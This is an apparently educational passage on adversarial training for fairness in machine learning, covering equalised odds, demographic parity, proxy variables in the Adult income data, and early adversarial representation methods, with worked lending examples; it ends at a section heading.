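# Adversarial learning for fairness: hiding group membership from a predictor's outputs, and whether equalised odds results

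## Equal error rates and why removing the group label does not produce them

Adversarial learning for fairness trains a predictive model so that its outputs reveal as little as possible about a person's sex, race or other sensitive group. The model, called the predictor, estimates an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A second model, the adversary, is trained at the same time to predict the borrower's group from the predictor's output, and the predictor is penalised when the adversary succeeds. Researchers began building such systems in the mid-2010s, and many of them adopted the fairness standard that the predictor should make errors at the same rates in every group.

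In the definition of that standard, X stands for the inputs, Y for the true outcome (1 or 0), Ŷ for the prediction, and Z for the protected attribute, the group label by which error rates should not differ.

### Error rates in two groups

Suppose a lender checks a predictor against the records of 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups. The positive outcome, Y = 1, is repayment.

| | Group A | Group B |
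|---|---|---|
| Repaid, prediction "repay" (true positives) | 40 | 12 |
| Repaid, prediction "default" (false negatives) | 10 | 8 |
| Defaulted, prediction "repay" (false positives) | 10 | 8 |
| Defaulted, prediction "default" (true negatives) | 40 | 72 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 8/80 = 10% |

The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the predictor marks as positive, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom it marks as positive, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). Many papers report the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. In the table, the positive outcome is repayment, and a borrower who would repay has a 40% chance of rejection in group B and a 20% chance in group A. Overall accuracy does not reveal this disadvantage, since the predictor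 is right about 84 people in group B and only 80 in group A. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that work on loan default often treats default as the positive outcome, which swaps the meanings of the two kinds of error.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned comparisons of this kind into two criteria. Equalised odds requires both rates to match:

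P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Under equalised odds, the prediction Ŷ is independent of the group Z given the true outcome Y, so anyone who already knows whether a borrower repaid learns nothing more about the borrower's group from the prediction.

Equal opportunity keeps only the half that concerns the favourable outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B, Y = 1).

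Here Ŷ is independent of Z among people with Y = 1, and the false positive rates may differ.

Both criteria were a reply to an older one, demographic parity, which ignores the true outcome and asks for equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B).

Demographic parity requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of group membership Z. Hardt and colleagues objected to it for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. And if repayment rates differ between groups, a predictor that is always right violates parity. Equalised odds allows the perfect predictor, but it also allows useless ones, such as a rule that approves everyone.

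The definition also applies to scores. If a credit score is independent of Z given Y, every cut-off applied to it gives equal error rates across groups. Equal error rates at one cut-off do not guarantee this independence, because the rates can still differ at another cut-off.

One objection to requiring equal error rates is that an optimal predictor will generally have different error rates in groups with different base rates (the share of a group with a positive outcome), so enforcing equality can mean serving some group worse than the lender could. *Classification* answers that the criterion draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes, and that measuring the rates gives a decision maker a reason to collect better data. It concedes more to a second objection, which is that equalised odds takes the recorded outcome as the measure of what people deserve. Where that record reflects past injustice,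 equalising error rates against it "does no good".

### Turning two differences into one number

A predictor rarely satisfies equalised odds exactly, so researchers report a gap. They do not agree on how to combine the two rate differences into that gap. In the table, the true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points and the false positive rates by 10.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) adds the absolute differences, which gives 30 points. The software library Fairlearn uses the larger difference, 20, by default and offers the mean, 15, as an option. The choice can reverse a ranking. A predictor with both differences at 18 points would rank ahead of the one in the table on the maximum (18 against 20) but behind it on the sum (36 against 30).

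Averaging the differences between groups can also hide unequal error rates. One measure in the toolkit AIF360 averages the signed differences in true and false positive rates, so opposite differences can cancel. If the predictor had approved 32 of the 80 defaulters in group B, that group's false positive rate would be 40%, 20 points above group A's, while its true positive rate would still be 20 points below. The signed average would then be zero, which AIF360's documentation equates with equality of odds, although neither rate is equal across the groups. A separate AIF360 measure averages absolute differences, which cannot cancel. Interpreting a reported gap of "0.05" therefore requires knowing which formula produced it.

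### Equal error rates against equal approval rates

The same 200 borrowers show why a lender can't simply require both equalised odds and demographic parity. The repayment rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Suppose the lender adjusts the predictor so that in group B, as in group A, it approves 80% of the people who repaid and 20% of those who defaulted. It now approves 32 of the 100 people in group B (16 of the 20 who repaid and 16 of the 80 who defaulted) and still approves 50 of the 100 in group A. Equalised odds holds exactly, but demographic parity fails because the approval rates differ by 18 percentage points.

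No cleverer repair would avoid this. Write p for a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR for the error rates that the groups now share. Then

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z) = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR),

and the difference in approval rates is (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B), here 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. It vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same result by another route, and the numbers in their hypothetical mortgage example show what the second escape amounts to. A bank's classifier selects 30% of the applicants who repay and 30% of those who do not, in both groups. Both criteria hold, and the selection carries no information about repayment.

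More accuracy makes the conflict worse, because a perfect predictor for the 200 borrowers would have an approval gap of 30 points. Starting from parity does not help either. If the lender approves 50 borrowers in each group, at least 30 of those approved in group B must be people who defaulted, so that group's false positive rate is at least 37.5%.

### The Adult income data

Much of the evidence about these criteria comes from one dataset, Adult (also known as Census Income), which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists 48,842 records from 1994 US census data, each with 14 features, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours, marital status, race and sex. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the records to that year's Current Population Survey and counted more than 300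 fairness papers that used them.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000. Because these rates differ, an accurate predictor on Adult cannot satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity.

Ding and colleagues think the income threshold in the Adult data is a more serious weakness than the data's age. In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income overall and the 89th among women. An ordinary logistic regression is 92.7% accurate on the women in Adult and 85% accurate overall. The higher figure for women does not show that the model favours them, because predicting a low income for every woman would already be right about 89% of the time. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, the size of the fairness violations changed,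 and so did the accuracy lost by applying standard remedies. The true positive rate for women is also measured on a small sample, since the test set used in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) has 16,281 people but only 590 women above the threshold. Ding and colleagues built replacements for Adult from more recent census surveys, including an income task with 1.66 million people from 2018.

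### Why deleting the label fails

The simplest remedy, known as fairness through unawareness, is to delete the group label from the inputs and train as usual. The 2025 paper *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* reports the usual view that deletion is generally not enough, because other variables encode group membership. It adds that critics also fault deletion for lowering accuracy for all groups.

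Such stand-ins are called proxies, and some are strong on their own. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the lending company Upstart, names ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. *Proxy Fairness* (2018) notes that, with sex and race removed from the inputs, a person in the Adult dataset may still be labelled "husband" or "wife". A proxy can also be strong for only a few people. Sharma gives the example of a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some people inside it. Its average correlation with the group may be low, but each "yes" identifies a member with certainty.

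Weak proxies are harder to deal with because they add up. If two groups are the same size and a feature's average differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation, guessing the group from that feature alone succeeds 54% of the time. With 100 independent, equally weak features, the best guess succeeds 84% of the time, though no single feature would look suspicious to an auditor. *Classification* gives the example of browsing histories, in which a visit to one website is very weak evidence of a person's sex but the whole history is strong evidence.

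Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, removed sex and marital status from the Adult dataset and trained classifiers to predict sex from the remaining features. The best reached about 86% accuracy, compared with 68% for always guessing "male". They then removed age, race and every feature that correlated noticeably with a sensitive one, which left six: education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. Classifiers still predicted sex with about 75% accuracy. The deletions also lowered the best accuracy among the income predictors from 87.0% to 83.8%.

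The evidence on error rates is weaker than the evidence that the group label can be recovered. Cornacchia and colleagues trained seven ordinary income models without sex and marital status, and the gaps in true positive rate between men and women were 2 to 8 percentage points. With only six features left, the gaps were 2 to 7 points. The test set included only about 165 women above the income threshold, so differences of this size could be noise. On a second dataset, the models predicted whether an area's violent crime was below the median. With race removed, the gaps between racial groups were much larger, at 28 to 40 points, but the test set had only 200 rows.

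Deleting the group label also removes information that a correction could use. Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy case with a group label r, equal to 0 or 1, and a measurement u that tends to be higher when r is 1. The outcome depends on the quantity that u measures. Ordinary training gives a predictor that weights the two inputs equally, roughly 0.7u + 0.7r before conversion to a probability. Deleting r leaves u, which still carries the group difference. When they trained for demographic parity with an adversary, the predictor became roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the group's contribution to u, a subtraction the predictor could not make without r as an input.

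If someone did find and delete every proxy, leaving only inputs that were wholly independent of the group, the predictions would be independent of the group too, which is demographic parity. By the earlier arithmetic, a predictor with any skill would then violate equalised odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, wherever base rates differ. Equal error rates require predictions to depend on the group only through the true outcome, and choosing which columns to drop is too imprecise to achieve that.

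### Training by gradients, and training against an opponent

One alternative is to keep the inputs and change what training rewards. A neural network, like the simpler logistic regression, is a formula with adjustable numbers, its weights W. Training begins with a loss L, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. The gradient of L lists how steeply the loss would rise with a small increase in each weight, and the training program moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

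W ← W − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step.

Training repeats this step many times, usually on small random batches of data, which is called stochastic gradient descent. A second aim can be added to the predictor's training as a second term in the loss. But error rates are based on counts of yes-or-no decisions, and a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every decision the same, so the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere and can't guide changes to the weights. A fairness term therefore needs to vary smoothly with the predictor's raw output, such as a probability of 0.63.

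A second network can supply that term. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea of networks with competing goals to Goodfellow and colleagues, who used it in 2014 to generate realistic pictures. One network produced images and another tried to distinguish them from real photographs, so each improvement in the second pushed the first to improve. For fairness, the second network is an adversary trained to predict Z from the predictor's output. Its loss is smooth, and a low value means that the output still reveals the group. Training therefore adjusts the adversary's weights to lower that loss and the predictor's weights to raise it, while also keeping the predictor's original loss on Y as low as possible. The adversary's inputs determine the fairness criterion. If it receives only Ŷ, training pushes the predictor towards demographic parity. If it also receives Y, it can already predict the group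 to some extent from the base rates, so the predictor is penalised only when Ŷ improves that prediction, which equalised odds rules out.

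## Hiding the group inside the network, 2015 to 2018

The first adversaries built for fairness were given the predictor's representation rather than its output. The representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from the input before it makes a prediction. A lender's network might turn fifty recorded facts about a borrower into eight numbers and estimate repayment from those eight alone. If the eight numbers contain no information about the group, then no decision based only on them can favour a group, whoever makes it and for whatever purpose. This protection extends beyond a single predictor, but it is harder to achieve than a fair set of outputs.

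### The first fairness adversary

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, joined four networks. An encoder turns the inputs X into a representation R. A predictor estimates the outcome Y from R, a decoder tries to rebuild X from R, and an adversary estimates the group Z from R. The combined loss is

L = αC + βD + γE,

where C is the decoder's squared error, E is the predictor's loss, and D measures the adversary's success. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each term. If a(R) is the adversary's estimate of the probability that Z = 1, then

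D = average of [Z log a(R) + (1 − Z) log(1 − a(R))].

This is the ordinary loss for probability estimates, known as log-loss or cross-entropy, with its sign changed. D is never above zero. It approaches zero when the adversary is confident and right about everyone, and it equals −0.69 when the groups are the same size and the adversary can do no better than answer "50%" each time. Training looks for

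min over encoder, decoder and predictor, max over adversary, of L.

Training adjusts the adversary's weights to raise D and all the other weights to lower L. With D alone, the encoder could defeat any adversary by giving everyone the same R, but R would then be useless for everything else. The other two terms prevent this. E keeps R useful for predicting Y, and C keeps information that might serve some later task. A designer with only one task in mind can set α to zero.

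Taken literally, the formula requires the best possible adversary for every version of the encoder, because a weak adversary understates what R reveals. Edwards and Storkey thought it unrealistic to train the adversary that far after each change, so they alternated, updating the adversary with one gradient step on one small batch of data and the other three networks with one step on the next. They had no proof that this process converges, but they knew it would stay at a solution if it reached one.

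They also described how training can stall when the adversary is too good, because the encoder receives only a weak gradient, or too poor, because the gradient is uninformative. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a ceiling such as 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a floor such as 60%, which sometimes helped.

For their main test, Edwards and Storkey used the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute, and about 100,000 US hospital records. The task on the hospital records was to predict readmission, and the protected attribute was whether the patient was Caucasian. The comparison method, published by Zemel and colleagues in 2013, assigns each person to one of a set of clusters chosen so that membership reveals little about the group. Edwards and Storkey trained each method with 100 random settings, chose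 the best on validation data, and repeated the exercise on five random splits. The score was

accuracy − t × (difference in positive prediction rates between groups),

for values of t from 0 to 3, so that a higher t puts more weight on fairness. The adversarial method had the better average score at every t on both datasets. On Adult the 95% confidence interval for the advantage excluded zero at most values of t, and on the hospital data it did so up to a t of about 2. Each interval rests on only five paired differences. Raising β relative to γ reduced the difference in prediction rates up to a point, after which more weight on the adversary had little effect.

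All of this concerns demographic parity. The adversary never receives the true outcome, and Edwards and Storkey did not report error rates by group, so their experiments give no evidence about equalised odds. They did show that the two-sided training could work on ordinary tabular data.

### Reversing a gradient

Edwards and Storkey were inspired by domain adaptation, the problem of making a model work on data that differ from its training data. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, considered a model that learns from labelled data from one source, such as computer-generated images, and must then work on unlabelled data from another, such as photographs. They trained an adversary to estimate which source an example came from, using the network's internal representation, and trained the encoder to make the two sources indistinguishable to the adversary.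 The same design becomes a fairness method when two groups of people replace the two sources.

The encoder and the adversary need opposite updates from the same loss. Write L_Y for the predictor's loss and L_Z for the adversary's. The three updates are

encoder: W_e ← W_e − η(∇L_Y − λ∇L_Z)

predictor: W_p ← W_p − η∇L_Y

adversary: W_a ← W_a − η∇L_Z

where each gradient is taken with respect to the weights on its own line and λ sets the strength of the adversary's influence. Only the minus sign in front of λ differs from the ordinary training of a network with two outputs. With a plus sign there, the encoder would help the adversary by making the groups easier to tell apart.

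Standard software does not subtract gradients in this way, so Ganin and Lempitsky inserted a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The software can then minimise L_Y + L_Z as usual, while the encoder is still trained to increase the adversary's loss.

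A network with one weight on each side of the reversal layer shows how the signs work. Suppose that a borrower from group A has a single input x = 1, that the encoder computes R = wx with w = 0.5, and that the adversary estimates the probability of group A as the logistic function of uR, with u = 2. The estimate is 73%. The adversary's loss falls as R rises, at a rate of 0.54 per unit, so the gradient with respect to R is −0.54. Ordinary training with a step size of 0.1 would increase w from 0.50 to about 0.55 and make the borrower's group easier to predict. The reversal layer, with λ = 1, turns −0.54 into +0.54, so w falls to about 0.45. The adversary's own gradient does not pass through the layer, so u rises slightly, which by itself would improve the estimate. After both updates the estimate for this borrower is 71%. For a borrower from group B with the same input, the signs are opposite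 and R rises. Over many borrowers, these updates bring the two groups' representations closer together, while the gradient of L_Y moves them towards whatever helps to predict repayment.

Early in training the adversary knows nothing, and its reversed gradient is noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore increased λ from 0 to 1 according to

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. The formula gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The longer account by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, also multiplies the adversary's own update by λ. That detail matters when λ starts near zero, because the adversary then hardly learns during the early phase. In the 2014 version it learns at full speed before it has any influence on the encoder.

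In the 2014 experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits with plain backgrounds recognised 57% of digits laid over patches of colour photographs. Gradient reversal raised this to 81%, against 99% for a network trained on labelled digits with photographic backgrounds. The method failed when the network was trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers. The results are encouraging but indirect evidence for fairness applications, where what matters is how much the representation still reveals about group membership. Domain adaptation succeeds if accuracy improves on the second source, even if the representation still reveals where an image came from.

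The reversal layer is still used. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) describes one that discourages an encoder from keeping information about gender while a second branch of the network predicts hiring scores. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies one to a language model and notes that it is practical because the encoder and the adversary learn in the same step, without the alternation that Edwards and Storkey needed. However, the layer does not ensure that the adversary is strong.

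A third recent example, *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), keeps λ at zero for the first five passes through the data. It also objects to the method as a whole, because the adversarial term penalises any information about the group, whether it is a misleading shortcut or a legitimate clinical signal. If a disease is more common in one sex, a representation that is highly informative about the disease also contains some information about sex, and the encoder is penalised for it. The same conflict arises in lending when repayment rates differ between groups.

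### Which examples the adversary sees

In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) found a way to soften that penalty without changing the networks. The predictor and the adversary can learn from different examples, and the adversary's examples determine which fairness criterion the predictor is trained to meet.

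An adversary trained only on borrowers who repaid can penalise only the group differences among those borrowers. If it cannot predict group membership from R, then R has the same distribution in both groups among people with Y = 1, and any predictor based on R will approve them at the same rate, which is equal opportunity. The encoder can still represent the groups differently among people who defaulted.

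| Examples given to the adversary | What holds if the encoder hides the group in them |
|---|---|
| All outcomes, in their natural proportions | Equal rates of positive predictions (demographic parity) |
| Only people with Y = 1 | Equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) |
| Only people with Y = 0 | Equal false positive rates |

Beutel and colleagues at Google cared about the adversary's data because a company often does not know its users' race or age, and these labels can be expensive to obtain. In their design, only the adversary's examples need a group label. The predictor trains on everyone, and the finished model can make a prediction without a person's group label.

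They tested the idea on the Adult data. The predictor and a gradient-reversed adversary shared the network's one hidden layer of 128 units, which served as the representation. They trained the network 10 times in each setting and averaged the results on a test set of 8,140 people. They set the decision cut-off so that the share of people predicted to earn more than $50,000 matched the share in the training data.

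Without an adversary, accuracy was 0.8233. The gap between men and women was 0.1076 in false positive rates (among low earners) and 0.0589 in true positive rates (among high earners), so the equalised odds gap, measured as the sum of the two, would be about 0.17. The gap in positive prediction rates was 0.1911.

The choice of training examples for the adversary had roughly the effect the argument predicts. Training it on high earners did most to close the gap among high earners, and likewise for low earners. Training it on equal numbers of high and low earners improved all three measures, including the difference in positive prediction rates.

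That last result needs some care, because the argument associates a mixed sample with demographic parity, and demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds on Adult. The conflict shrinks when the sample is balanced. Suppose the adversary's sample contains repayers and defaulters in equal numbers within each group. The approval rate in that sample is then the average of the true and false positive rates, so hiding the group equalises

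(TPR + FPR) / 2

across groups. For the lender in the earlier example this average is 50% in group A and 35% in group B. A predictor with perfect accuracy would score 50% in both and pay no penalty, although it would violate demographic parity among the actual applicants. A balanced sample therefore brings the training closer to equalised odds, but not all the way. A predictor that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in one group, and 60% and 40% in the other, has equal averages and unequal error rates.

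The balance between men and women mattered even more. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men. When Beutel and colleagues gave the adversary the same mix, the results varied widely between runs with the same settings. With equal numbers of men and women, the results were more consistent and all the gaps shrank much further. Accuracy also fell further, so part of the difference is that a balanced sample strengthens the adversary's effect at the same λ.

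The standard sample for training the adversary was 2,000 people, but in most settings as few as 500, or 1.5% of the training data, had a marked effect on the gaps. An audit of the outcome would need more than 500 labels. Only about 11% of the women in Adult are high earners, so a random sample of 500 people would include fewer than 20 such women, far too few to measure their true positive rate.

### A score that limits the gap

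Beutel and colleagues' method offers equal opportunity for one outcome class at a time. To pursue equalised odds, the adversary has to look for the group within each outcome class and add up what it finds. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, by Madras, Creager, Pitassi and Zemel, gave the adversary the true outcome Y along with the representation and scored its guesses as follows:

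score = (share of A identified + share of B identified − 1) among people with Y = 1, plus the same quantity among people with Y = 0.

An adversary that learns nothing from R scores zero. For example, if it always guesses "A", it identifies all of group A and none of group B, which gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A perfect adversary scores 2. Each of the four combinations of group and outcome counts equally, however many people it contains.

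The equalised odds gap of any classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions from R can't exceed the best possible adversary's score. The gap here is the difference between groups in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates.

The proof builds an adversary from the predictor. Suppose the lender's predictor takes R as input and approves 80% of repayers in group A and 60% in group B. An adversary can run this predictor and guess "A" whenever it approves and "B" whenever it rejects. Among people who repaid, this rule correctly identifies 80% of group A and 40% of group B, which adds 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 to the adversary's score, equal to the difference in true positive rates. Among people who defaulted, the predictor approves 20% of group A and 10% of group B, so the rule correctly identifies 20% of group A and 90% of group B. This adds 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1, the difference in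 false positive rates. The total is 0.3, the predictor's equalised odds gap.

The same argument works for any approval rates. If the classifier approves a share p_A of group A and a share p_B of group B within some outcome class, the rule scores p_A + (1 − p_B) − 1 = p_A − p_B there. If that is negative, the adversary swaps its guesses and scores p_B − p_A. Either way it scores the absolute difference, and adding the scores for the two outcome classes gives the gap. The best adversary does at least this well, so its score is at least the gap. If the best adversary scores 0.05, no classifier built on R can have true positive rates that differ between the groups by more than five percentage points.

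The guarantee holds for the best possible adversary, but training produces only the one that gradient steps find. If a stronger adversary exists, the observed score is too low and a classifier's gap may exceed it. The proof requires an adversary that can do whatever the classifier does and can apply a different rule to each outcome class. Ganin and colleagues state a similar condition for domain adaptation, where the functions available to the adversary should include all those available to the predictor. A low score from a small adversary network therefore does not guarantee a small gap for a large downstream classifier. The proof also applies to the population, so a low score on training data does not limit the gap on new data.

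Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, arguing that making every possible adversary fail can be too hard to optimise in practice. They replaced the adversary's guesses with an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's representations would have to move to match the other's. Their method addresses demographic parity and the equal treatment of similar individuals, and does not condition on the true outcome.

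The adversary in the proof uses only the classifier's decision and the true outcome. For a single predictor, an adversary given the predictor's output instead of R would therefore be enough, and Zhang and colleagues published such a method in the same year. Madras and colleagues gave their adversary the representation because they wanted the guarantee to cover classifiers that did not exist yet. They imagined a data owner who sells representations to other firms and cannot control how they are used. Some of these firms will want only accuracy, and others may want to discriminate.

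### Groups of unequal size

The other change from Edwards and Storkey's method was to weight the groups equally. Edwards and Storkey trained the adversary with cross-entropy averaged over all examples, so a group with 95% of the people has 95% of the influence on the adversary. In domain adaptation, Ganin and colleagues had also used cross-entropy, but they averaged it separately over each source, which gives the two sources equal weight.

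Madras and colleagues illustrated the problem with a representation that consists of a single yes-or-no bit:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit = 0 | 92% of everyone | 3% |
| Bit = 1 | 3% | 2% |

The bit is 1 for 3 in 95 members of group 0 and for 2 in 5 members of group 1. A classifier that approves people whose bit is 1 would approve 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a difference of 37 points. An adversary trained with cross-entropy learns the correct probabilities of belonging to group 1, which are 3% for a person whose bit is 0 and 40% for a person whose bit is 1. Both are below one half, so it predicts group 0 for everyone, and those predictions don't show that the bit is related to group membership. If the two groups are weighted equally, the best rule is to predict group 1 whenever the bit is 1. The score for this rule, the sum of its accuracies on the two groups minus 1,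 is 92/95 + 2/5 − 1 = 0.37, which matches the difference in approval rates.

The example slightly overstates the fault. Training uses the adversary's probabilities, which still differ (3% and 40%), rather than its final guesses. Knowing the bit reduces the average cross-entropy from 0.199 to 0.167, so the encoder still gains something by hiding it. But this reward is small. If the two groups were the same size and the bit's distribution within each group stayed the same, knowing the bit would reduce the cross-entropy by 0.115, more than three times as much. An encoder that must balance this reward against accuracy will therefore leave more of the difference in place when one group is small. This is consistent with Beutel and colleagues' finding that balanced samples had a much stronger effect. Hiding the group perfectly would satisfy either loss, so the choice of loss matters most when training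 hides the group only partly.

The balanced score relies on yes-or-no guesses, which have no useful gradient, so Madras and colleagues replaced them with probabilities and used the absolute error. They concede that this error can be difficult to optimise. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes a successor, CFair, that trains two adversaries, one for each outcome class, and judges each by a balanced error rate. Like the earlier method, CFair weights the groups equally within each outcome class.

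On the Adult data, Madras and colleagues tested their encoder by freezing it and training a new classifier on its output with no fairness term. They compared encoders trained for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds over a range of penalties, taking the median of seven runs for each. When the gap between groups on a criterion had to be small, the encoder trained for that criterion gave the most accurate classifier. At larger gaps the ranking was uneven, which they attributed to the instability of adversarial training. In the comparison for demographic parity, the balanced score outperformed cross-entropy at small gaps.

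### Reusing the representation for other tasks

The data owner's buyers may want to predict outcomes that the owner never considered. Madras and colleagues simulated this with insurance claims and medical records for more than 60,000 patients from the Heritage Health dataset. The protected attribute was age, split at 70. The outcome used in adversarial training was whether a patient had a non-zero Charlson index, a measure of other illnesses used to estimate the risk of death over the next several years. After training the encoder, they froze it and trained new classifiers, with no fairness term, on 10 other tasks. Each task was to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for a particular kind of condition that year.

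They had to change the training to make this work, because an encoder that keeps only what helps to predict the Charlson index discards information that other tasks need. They turned the decoder on, so that R had to retain enough information to reconstruct the patient's record. Results improved when they dropped the Charlson prediction from the loss, though the adversary still received the Charlson index as the true outcome.

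The table gives the equalised odds gap, the sum of the two rate differences, for six of the ten tasks. The task names are the dataset's codes for types of condition.

| Task | Classifier trained on the raw data | Representation trained without a fairness term | Representation trained with an output adversary | Representation trained with a representation adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUMENT | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.450 | 0.199 |
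| ARTHSPIN | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.337 | 0.188 |
| RESPR4 | 0.181 | 0.160 | 0.091 | 0.051 |
| METAB3 | 0.510 | 0.579 | 0.478 | 0.439 |
| SKNAUT | 0.324 | 0.125 | 0.315 | 0.155 |
| INFEC4 | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.044 |

The representation adversary gave the smallest gap on seven of the 10 tasks. On METAB3, a fifth model, a representation trained with a conventional fairness penalty, had a slightly smaller gap of 0.436. The adversary's average gap over all 10 tasks was 0.158, compared with 0.261 for classifiers trained on the raw data and between 0.23 and 0.25 for the other three representations. Its average gap was thus about 40% smaller than with the raw data, although the paper's text gives the reduction as about 20%. It reduced accuracy only slightly more than the other representations did.

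These improvements are large, but the error rates are still far from equal. On METAB3, the gaps between older and younger patients in true and false positive rates still added up to 44 percentage points. The paper reports one figure for each model and task and doesn't measure how much it would vary if the training were repeated.

The guarantee does not explain the improvement either. The adversary was trained to predict age among patients with the same Charlson status, whereas equalised odds on a new task compares patients with the same status on that task. A representation that hides age in the first comparison can still reveal it in the second. Whether the benefit carries over depends on how the tasks are related, and the experiment tested only these 10.

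In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) considered two different tasks on the same population, where the two groups' base rates differ on at least one task. They proved that no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds for both.

The argument is short. Let f be the true outcome of the first task and g the true outcome of the second. If R allows perfect accuracy on both, then f and g are themselves classifiers that someone could build on R. The guarantee would require g to satisfy equalised odds when f is the true outcome, so P(g = 1 | f = 1) and P(g = 1 | f = 0) must be the same in both groups. It would also require the reverse, so P(f = 1 | g = 1) and P(f = 0 | g = 1) must be the same in both groups too. But within each group, Bayes' rule gives

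P(f = 1) / P(f = 0) = [P(f = 1 | g = 1) / P(f = 0 | g = 1)] × [P(g = 1 | f = 0) / P(g = 1 | f = 1)].

Everything on the right is the same in both groups, so the left side is as well, and the base rates of the first task must be equal. Exchanging f and g gives the same result for the second task, which contradicts the assumption. (Where a term is zero, the same steps work with g = 0 in place of g = 1, unless the tasks are identical or exact opposites.)

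The theorem's standard is demanding because it requires both perfect accuracy and protection against every possible classifier. Madras and colleagues measured ordinary classifiers trained to be accurate, and the proof does not rule out smaller gaps for those. *Fair Representation* (2021) is more hopeful about the same conflict and argues that a representation can guarantee approximate fairness on unknown tasks, though it will be less informative about outcomes. Lechner and colleagues have another result that is harder to dismiss. Even if the task stays the same, a change in who applies can break the guarantee, because error rates depend on the mix of people within each group. For any classifier that makes some errors, apart from trivial cases, they construct a population in which the two groups' error rates differ widely.

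In a later experiment, the protection also proved unreliable on new data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, trained the 2018 method and several others 20 times on different random samples from each dataset, including Adult and Heritage Health. They set a ceiling on the difference in positive prediction rates between groups, ranging from 0.04 to 0.16 on Adult, and looked for settings that met it on validation data. The 2018 method could meet the ceiling on validation data but often exceeded it on test data, even for the task it was trained on. On Heritage Health, with sex as the protected attribute, it failed more often when the task changed from predicting the Charlson index to predicting age.

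Their main measure was demographic parity, so the result is only indirect evidence about equalised odds. The likely cause, overfitting to the data used for training and selection, would affect either criterion. Luo and colleagues proposed training a separate adversary after the encoder is finished, testing it on held-out data, and withholding the representation if it fails the test. Their method stayed under the ceiling in at least 90% of trials.

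Madras and colleagues had made a simpler check on the health data. They trained a separate network to predict the patient's age group from the finished representation. It was right 76.1% of the time, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger age group. For the other representations in the comparison, the figure was between 78.4% and 78.7%. By this measure, the adversary had removed a little over half of the advantage that the representation gave in guessing a patient's age group.

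Some of the remainder may be harmless. Equalised odds allows a representation to reveal the group as far as the true outcome does, and the separate network was not given that outcome. Among the 200 borrowers in the earlier example, a representation that recorded only whether each person repaid would satisfy equalised odds exactly. Someone who guessed "A" for everyone who repaid and "B" for everyone who defaulted would still guess correctly for 130 of the 200, or 65%, compared with 50% by chance. Testing whether 76.1% reflects a failure of the training or only the link between age and illness would require giving the separate network each patient's Charlson status, which the adversary had.

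## The 2018 method: an adversary that sees the prediction and the true outcome

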